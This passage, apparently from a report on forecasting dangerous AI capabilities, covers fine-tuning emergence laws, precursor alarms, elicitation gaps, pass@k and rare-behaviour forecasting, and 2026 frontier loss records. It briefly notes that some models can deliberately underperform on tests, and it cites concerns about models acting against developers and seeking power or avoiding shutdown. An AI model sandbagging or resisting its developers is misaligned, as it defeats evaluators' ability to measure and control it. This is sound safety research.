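Even a well-chosen precursor doesn't show how much more training a model needs to gain the dangerous skill. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in the hardest case, where every available model scores at about chance. They fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models parts of the solution.

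They found that fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. To turn this into a forecast, they took versions of a small model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on different numbers of examples. They then described the scores with a line that stays flat and turns upward at a certain loss:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

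Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B the score before the skill appears, E the loss at which scores begin to rise, and A the steepness of the rise. A second formula, which they call an emergence law, describes how that turning point moves with the number of examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

They estimated k, α and C from the fine-tuned models. They then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to calculate the loss at which a model should begin to manage the task without fine-tuning.

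Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted it using only the smallest model and checked the forecast against the other two. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, Commonsense QA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences. On all four, the predicted loss at the turning point was within 0.1 of the true value, which was their standard for success. The method's probability estimates usually peaked near the right answer, with a tail towards later emergence.

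An error of 0.1 in loss can still mean a large error in compute. According to the loss formula that Arora and Goyal used, a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens would need about 4.4 times as much compute to lower its loss by that amount. The conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on different text. Some of the forecasts were off by much less than 0.1.

Snell and colleagues tested how early their forecast would work by removing the strongest versions of the small model step by step. It still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on Commonsense QA. Forecasts from weaker models failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 worked with a thousand times less compute, but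 only for programming problems that its small models could already sometimes solve.

Snell and colleagues also tested their fine-tuning method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. The method predicted that larger versions would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this prediction would require training a larger Llama 2 on the same text. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning reveals abilities that the small model already has or speeds up their development. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

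Using the method on a hazardous skill would itself create a hazard. The most informative fine-tuning sets often contained a few hundred examples, so a developer would need hundreds of examples of the harmful work, and the small models trained on them would acquire some of the skill. The forecast could also give too late a date for a model that others can modify. A thief could fine-tune a stolen copy, so the danger would begin at the earlier turning point, seen after fine-tuning, rather than the later one that the method is meant to predict.

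### A precursor inside the model

Some researchers look for early signs in a model's internal workings, where part of a mechanism may form before the skill that depends on it. The best-studied example is the *induction head*, an attention head that lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

If a text contains A B C and later A B, a model with an induction head will predict C next. This requires two steps. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* adds to each token a record of the token before it, so C carries the information that it followed B. In a later layer, the induction head attends to the token that followed B, which is C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

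This ability appears abruptly. In one set of models described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads formed during a short period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' use of earlier text improved sharply at the same time. Researchers then changed the design so that a single layer could perform both steps. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop this ability, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the skill.

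Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, asked whether the previous-token head could predict when induction would arrive in a particular training run. Howe trained 30 small two-layer models, which differed only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe set an alarm to go off when the score for previous-token attention reached 0.10, and counted induction as present when the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 units of loss in two consecutive checks.

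The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of training. The skill almost always appeared earlier in runs with earlier alarms (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it detected the change as it happened. A forecasting method therefore needs separate scores for accuracy and lead time.

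Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how far the actual arrival strayed from the forecast of 975 steps after the alarm, then set a range wide enough to cover 90% of such errors, a technique called split conformal prediction. The range was about 300 steps wide and contained the true arrival in all 15 remaining runs. That is a good result, but 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true coverage rate as low as 82%, at the 95% confidence level.

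Howe also checked for false alarms by setting up training runs in which induction could not develop. Ten used text without repetition and five used models with only one layer, and the alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction. The previous-token head formed even where induction was impossible, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked.

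The precursor was still necessary for induction but no longer predicted it. Howe therefore sounded the alarm only when the internal signal and an early improvement in copying appeared at the same check. This rule gave no false alarms in either language and a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the second. Across the whole project, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when the alarm suited the language, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

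For the blind tests, Howe publicly recorded the original rule, unchanged, before training new models. The predicted range contained the arrival in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in six blocked runs.

But halving either the learning rate or the batch size (how much text the model processes per training step) made the delay between alarm and skill about 2.3 times as long, so a fixed delay would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the skill's emergence. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For example, if the alarm comes at step 6,000, the rule predicts that the skill will emerge between steps 6,660 and 8,160. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the skill emerged within the predicted range in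 all five runs.

Public models show the same order, although their developers saved too few versions to test the timing. The previous-token head came first in all seven series that Howe examined, from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families. OLMo-2 had the precursor but not the skill after 1 billion tokens, and the next saved version, after 21 billion, had both. Skills can also fade during training, as when the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads. An evaluator who tested only the finished model would have underestimated what earlier versions could do.

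Howe's result goes beyond most earlier work on precursors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that in nearly all such studies, researchers found the precursor after training and then looked back through saved versions of the model. These studies showed that circuits for recalling facts form before the model learns the facts, and that attention to sentence structure forms before grammatical ability.

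Predicting a hazardous skill this way would be much harder. Researchers knew what induction depends on, but nobody has identified the internal precursors of most dangerous skills. Howe also calibrated the forecast on many cheap runs, while a developer usually trains a frontier model once and has no comparison runs in which the skill cannot form. The warning time can also depend on the training method, as Howe found in earlier experiments on *grokking*, in which a model that has memorised its training examples suddenly generalises much later. A forecaster tuned to give few false alarms gave 10,400 steps' notice under familiar conditions, but its warning time collapsed when the training method changed.

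The warning also comes late. If the 84% rule held for a large run and a dangerous skill arrived on day 90, the warning would come on day 76, two weeks earlier. That would be enough time to pause the run, but probably not to build protections that take months.

### When the warning comes too late

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that developers can rely on a precursor appearing in time. They describe three scenarios. In the intended one, evaluators detect the precursor early enough to put protections in place. In another, the dangerous skill follows the precursor so quickly that it arrives before the next test. In the worst, the dangerous skill appears without an earlier precursor, for instance because a third factor produces both at once. Better elicitation could do this by improving a model's performance on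 both the easy and the dangerous task.

A simple calculation puts all three on one scale. Let g be the compute at which the dangerous skill appears, divided by the compute at which evaluators could first detect the precursor. Let r be the growth in compute from one test to the next. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls in the gap is

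log g / log r,

up to a maximum of 1. The intended scenario is safe when g is at least r. The chance of warning falls as g shrinks below r, and when g is 1 there is no warning.

Suppose a developer repeated their forecast each time compute grew fourfold. Based on the measurements of Snell and colleagues, at least one forecast would always come in time for MMLU, which had a 4.3-fold lead. The chance would be 98% for GSM8K, 60% for CoLA and 46% for Commonsense QA. A useful warning must also leave time to act. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a fourfold lead would last about seven months and a twofold lead less than four.

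A short gap between a precursor and a skill can look like no gap in the records. Without the version of OLMo-2 saved after 1 billion tokens, the two would have seemed to appear together. More frequent testing can reveal a gap that earlier tests missed, so it is the obvious response to the second scenario. Google DeepMind increased its testing after Gemini 2.5 triggered a warning. Google DeepMind (2025) set out a revised framework, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels to help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

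More tests do not help if evaluators are wrong about the order in which skills appear. Pistillo and Stix's strict definition seems to rule out this error, because a model cannot acquire a skill before something that the skill requires. But evaluators must first know what those requirements are. Barnett and Thiergart noted in their earlier paper that an AI system might reach a dangerous result by a route that needs none of the skills on the evaluators' list. The expected order sometimes failed even for the simple combined tasks that Liu and colleagues studied, and it held even less consistently in Google DeepMind's hacking tests.

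Karnofsky's limit evals are a fallback for the third scenario. They test for the dangerous skill almost directly, so they don't depend on the order in which abilities appear, but they require a finished model and cannot forecast the next one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough testing could catch a sudden new capability for misuse before release, as long as nobody steals the model first. They consider this insufficient for a model that might act against its developers, because training it and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control before release.

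## Experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the effort

Scaling curves, fine-tuned small models and precursor tests all rely on measured scores, which depend on how hard the testers tried. Researchers can measure how much effort matters by keeping the model fixed and varying its tools, instructions, budget and number of attempts. A model's *elicitation gap* is the difference between its score in an ordinary test and the best score anyone can get from it. If the gap is large, a curve through ordinary scores will be misleading, however many models it includes.

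### One model, two sets of tools

The best-known example uses CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark. Its software-flaw tests barely correlated with general ability in the study by Ren and colleagues. In the original format, a model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw, without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's average score on one class of flaws was 5%. Meta concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

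Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format was unrealistically hard because human researchers find flaws by trial and error. Their Project Naptime gave models room to reason, tools for reading code and observing a running program, and an automatic check of each answer. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% when the best of ten attempts counted, compared with 12% for ten attempts in the original format.

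Weaker models gained less from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2% to 4% with one attempt and from 19% to 21% with twenty. Using the tools means making several correct calls in a row, which smaller models seldom managed. Some of their trouble came from the prompt, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, scored 26% after twenty attempts, and 72% once Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt explaining the task.

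More effort can also reveal faults in the test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% on a second class of flaws after twenty attempts with the tools, but some of the problems had an easy solution that their designers had not intended. Without that solution, the score was 55%.

### What an improvement is worth in training compute

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

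gain = C′ / C.

C is the training compute of the improved model, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They usually looked for a published case in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound on C′. For example, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, helped by a second model that rated 100 candidate solutions, beat the 175-billion-parameter version on grade-school maths problems. The larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute.

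| Improvement | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20× on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| A model that rates 100 solutions | Over 26× on maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10× on programming | None | 80× |
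| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | Over 67× on hard maths, about 5× on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people who could not afford to train a frontier model could therefore improve one they had access to.

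The lower bounds are more trustworthy than the exact estimates. When Davidson and colleagues extended a straight line to estimate the gain from fine-tuning on science papers, they got 1,700× on one maths benchmark, or 1.2 million× when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. Gains can also be specific to certain tasks. Training GPT-3 on human feedback gave a gain of over 3,900× at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks.

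Reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, arrived after that review. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from 2025, estimates how much extra pretraining compute would give the same improvement. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT series, then found where the curve reached the score of o1, the first reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, o1 performed like a GPT-4o with about nine times the compute. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

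On a multiplicative scale, about half the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking that it made possible, or roughly threefold from each. About 10% of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement. The estimates depend on guesses about which models share a base (o3 may come from GPT-4o or from GPT-4.1), and they ignore other improvements made at the same time.

The newer *TasteVal* (2026) found a smaller gain from adding structure around a model that already reasons at length. It scores AI systems by how efficiently they use compute in research experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 did better as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to maximum. Adding a program that made it think even more gave an estimated gain of 1.38×, at 53% more cost. The test used only six tasks, and the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the program may have made no difference.

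Large increases in reinforcement learning compute also produce smaller gains than their size suggests. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much compute at run time. Developers could make such large increases because they started from so little. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, ten times as much post-training raises total compute by 9%. Once pretraining and post-training use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A forecaster who adds pretraining and post-training compute together and reads a score off an old curve will therefore get the wrong answer.

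The gains may also be less evenly spread. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that pretraining gives a model up to about three bits of new information per token, while a long task marked only right or wrong gives at most one bit after thousands or millions of tokens. The essay conjectures that reinforcement learning therefore gives models deep skill in the subjects chosen for training and little elsewhere. If so, skills that developers train heavily will more often improve faster than general scores, a change that observational scaling laws miss.

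### Shifting the curve and tilting it

The effect of an improvement on a forecast depends on whether small and large models gain equally. The invented family from earlier scored 2%, 5% and 12% at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and its fitted line reached 50% at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an improvement is worth ten times the compute at every size, the line reaches 50% at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead.

Suppose instead that the improvement does nothing for the smallest model, is worth about 3× for the middle one and 10× for the largest, and keeps growing at that rate. The line then also becomes steeper and crosses 50% at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who measured the gain only on the middle model and assumed it was the same everywhere would expect the crossing at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than seven times too high. Retesting all three models would reveal the steeper slope, because they would score 2%, 8% and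 26%.

The Naptime results show how a forecast based on training compute can miss the effect of better tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If the same ratio holds for the Turbo versions, a logistic curve through their original scores of 2% and 5% reaches 50% at about 1,300 times GPT-4's compute. With the tools, the two models scored 4% and 71%, so GPT-4 Turbo was already above 50%. A curve through two points is very rough, but testing more models in the original format would have made the forecast look more precise without accounting for the tools.

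Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the tilt under controlled conditions. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they described the score by

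R = R₀ + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where C is the reinforcement learning compute, R₀ the score at a reference amount C₀, and B the gain from each tenfold increase. Pretraining loss predicted the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning well. B itself rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so models with more pretraining started higher and also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

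Because this gain grows regularly, forecasters can include it in the formula. If they measured the benefit of reinforcement learning on a small model and assumed it was the same for larger ones, they would predict that capabilities arrive later than they do. Giving a model repeated attempts before reinforcement learning may partly reveal what the training will make reliable. For all but the smallest models, the training raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt but barely changed the share solved within sixteen, so much of what it made reliable was something the model could already do. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before.

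AISI found a similar tilt across generations of models, with faster progress at larger budgets. *More compute, more capability* measures models' *time horizon* on hacking tasks, which here means the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had a horizon of about 14 hours, and the trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. Extending that trend by a year gives a horizon of about 12 hours, which is less than current models achieve with the larger budget. Extending the steeper trend at the larger budget by a year gives about 240 hours.

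In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in different subjects. On most benchmarks, the budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. The models could submit many answers, and in one version they were told after each whether it was right. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones at large budgets, as in AISI's hacking tests. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. Someone trying to make a biological weapon gets slower and less certain feedback, so hacking forecasts are probably more sensitive to the budget than biological ones.

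A model that reaches its budget limit may not do better with a larger one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model used up its tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget brought negligible improvement. The only way to find out whether more budget helps is to raise it until the score stops rising. Even this will not reveal the full ability of a model that underperforms on purpose, which AISI found some models can do when prompted.

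Forecasts can also go wrong when the models in a series receive unequal effort. If a developer tunes its tools for its newest model and reuses old scores for the smaller ones, it has in effect tuned the small models too little, and its forecast will be too early. If it tests every model with tools designed for the oldest, the forecast will be too late. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. That makes the comparison fair, but the best method for a small model may still differ from the best one for a large model, as the missing sentence in Gemini Flash's prompt showed.

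### Predicting many attempts from a few

Extra attempts are the easiest form of effort to add. Davidson and colleagues describe a 300-million-parameter programming model that, given a million attempts per problem, beat a 9-billion-parameter version given 1,000. The extra attempts were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold. Testing every model a million times takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from a small sample.

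If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a set of problems, the forecaster needs the average of this quantity, which depends on how p varies between problems. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half the problems and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The model will solve about 5% of all problems with one attempt each, 33% with ten, 55% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. With ten attempts per problem, it would almost never solve any given problem in the harder half, so the forecaster could not tell these problems from impossible ones.

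The most common method plots the success rate against the number of attempts, both on logarithmic scales, and extends a straight line. In this example, a line through the results for one and ten attempts predicts a success rate of over 200% at a hundred attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the method often predicted pass rates above 100% on real data too. The method also treats estimates for different numbers of attempts as independent, although they come from the same samples. An earlier alternative, which sorted problems into bins by their measured success rate, consistently predicted too little success at high numbers of attempts, so it would understate the risk from a dangerous skill.

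Their remedy has two parts. First, they assume that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that best fit the raw counts of successes and failures. When α is 1, the average chance of success within k attempts is k/(β + k), which rises toward 100% as k grows but never passes it. Second, they make each new attempt on a problem with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest problems determine how the average chance of success grows when k is large.

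Kazdan and colleagues tested this on programming problems, mathematics and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts at each problem. With a budget of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted success within up to 1,000 attempts, and their forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets. On the real data, they could not clearly separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the new fit, though the rule helped on artificial data with a few very hard problems.

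The method cannot measure success rates below about one in 10,000. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is untrue when an agent reads an error message and tries something else. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts worked least well on tasks where the model acts in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. For those tasks, a forecast based on independent attempts may greatly underestimate what one long attempt can do.

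### Predicting the worst response among many

A developer also has to consider that many people will ask a model different things. A test may contain a thousand queries, while a widely used model receives billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for using a small set of queries to predict the most dangerous response in a much larger set. In its summary of the work, Anthropic compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to estimate how cold it is further down.

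The first step is to measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The second step is to convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use for rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share S of queries scoring above ψ satisfies

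log S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

for high enough scores. In a set of n queries, about one should exceed the level that a fraction 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives a power law for the worst query's probability Q(n):

−log Q(n) = K × n^(−c),

where K and c follow from a and b. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 will have 1.7%, and the worst of a million will have 6.5%. A harmful answer that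 practically never appeared in a test could therefore still be a real danger in wide use.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four Claude models. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, so the longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimating is the safer error here, but the tendency to overestimate grew as the forecasts reached further.

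The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, more than a factor of ten, which is already a wide tolerance. But many of the probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error would not matter to a developer. The method did better in a more realistic test, where the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. The average error in that test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was five percentage points.

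*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extended the idea by using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries would exceed a given risk, and the estimates were reliable on the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tuned the model to make forecasts of its worst behaviour more reliable.

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. This assumption fails when attackers study a model and change their approach, or when ordinary users find new uses for it. Their experiments also cross only three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion in real use crosses six.

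The method's main limitation is that it queries the model being tested, so that model must already exist. It can replace 90,000 test queries with 900, but measuring each query's probability by sampling can take 100 to 500 responses. To forecast a larger model's worst response before training it, a developer would have to fit a and b for several smaller models and extrapolate both to the larger size, which Jones and colleagues did not attempt.

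## OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released records of the pretraining loss of their successive frontier models. With these records, outsiders could check whether compute still predicts loss, and whether loss still predicts ability, in the models that matter most for safety. The published scaling ladders can't show this because they stop far below the frontier.

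### Thirteen models and a sudden bend

On 22 November, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out code from its codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

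For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 points. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

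The slower line averages two different periods. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception, and says the new improvement in pretraining began with GPT-5.3. The recent rate is equivalent to about two drops a year as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and OpenAI had not previously made several drops of that size in a row.

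A forecaster who had extended the slower line from February to November 2026 would have expected loss to fall by about 0.02. At the later rate, it fell by about 0.12. The forecast would have missed by 0.10, or roughly an eighth of the loss, whereas the best scaling ladders miss by less than 1%. Predicting with a ladder is easier because the team knows the recipe and compute of the model it is predicting, while someone extending a line through release dates has to guess both.

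### More progress than compute alone would buy

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further increase in compute removes less of the loss above the floor. If L is the loss, h the floor, γ the exponent of the scaling law and g the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of effective compute, then

yearly fall in loss = γ × g × (L − h).

If the yearly fall in loss becomes 7.1 times as large while L − h shrinks, g must grow to more than 7.1 times its earlier value. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor, h, for its code. If h were 0.5 and loss had gone from 0.90 to 0.80, g would have to be about 9.5 times as large as before.

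The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how much effective compute this would take. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's. If the same law held all the way down, reaching 0.76 would take about 140 times GPT-4's effective compute with a floor of zero, and about 360 times with a floor of 0.5. Those figures are too low if GPT-4 also had better algorithms than GPT-3.5, since effective compute would then have grown more than tenfold between them. If GPT-4's training used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, getting the whole improvement from more operations alone would have taken at least 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

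Most of the improvement probably did not come from adding compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases are Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute as a yardstick because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

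Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which is a problem for anyone who fits benchmark scores to them. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by a factor of three, their fitted curve will put a capability threshold at three times the compute a model really needs, and a regulator watching for training runs of that size will act too late.

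### Why loss might have fallen faster

OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, argues that the bend fits what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat.

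Anthropic's record gives this account some support. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports METR's reading of it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. If catching up explains much of the bend in OpenAI's curve, one would expect a smaller bend at a company that had not stalled. Catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic's curve bent at all. The two companies use different test data, so one can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels.

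AI systems that help with research could have sped up progress at both companies. This explanation matters most for forecasting, because AI assistance might sustain or increase the faster rate, while a backlog of improvements eventually runs out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are changing work at the company. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads its charts as showing that researchers' use of coding tools has risen by about 900% since July. Lines of code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled out. Progress in pretraining depends on experiments, so this levelling out is evidence against a large speedup from AI.

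The timing also suggests that AI labour doesn't fully explain the change in loss. The loss trend bent in February, five months before the surge in tool use began, although earlier and lighter use may have helped. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI labour has already made AI progress about twice as fast, and that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning. A doubling would explain only part of a sevenfold change in loss. Pachocki also expects the big effect to come later. According to overfeed.news, he thinks an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

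Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, and models differ in how they cut text into tokens. If a passage takes 1,000 tokens and the loss is 0.90, its total loss is 900. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens would give a loss of 1.00 for the same total. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If they don't, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, the record would understate progress in 2024, making the years before 2026 look too flat and the later acceleration too sharp. But the tokenizer changed almost two years before the bend, so the change could not have caused the steep fall itself.

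Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of testing on code. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on it could fall much faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested something close to this by measuring the loss of the base models of 19 public reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, using only text from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated. That weakens the objection, but losses on single datasets agreed less consistently, and OpenAI tests only on its own code. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, and the milder bend at Anthropic, which also tests on its own code, is another reason to think some of it is real.

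The public data are not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed to the sevenfold change. Catching up probably explains a large part of the change, since it fits both the long plateau and the smaller change at Anthropic. If catching up explains nearly all of it, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog.

### The same loss with very different abilities

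Testing the other link in the chain, from loss to ability, requires a measure of ability that covers many models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, explains that the method can therefore score models that have taken different sets of tests.

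For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula

P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b)),

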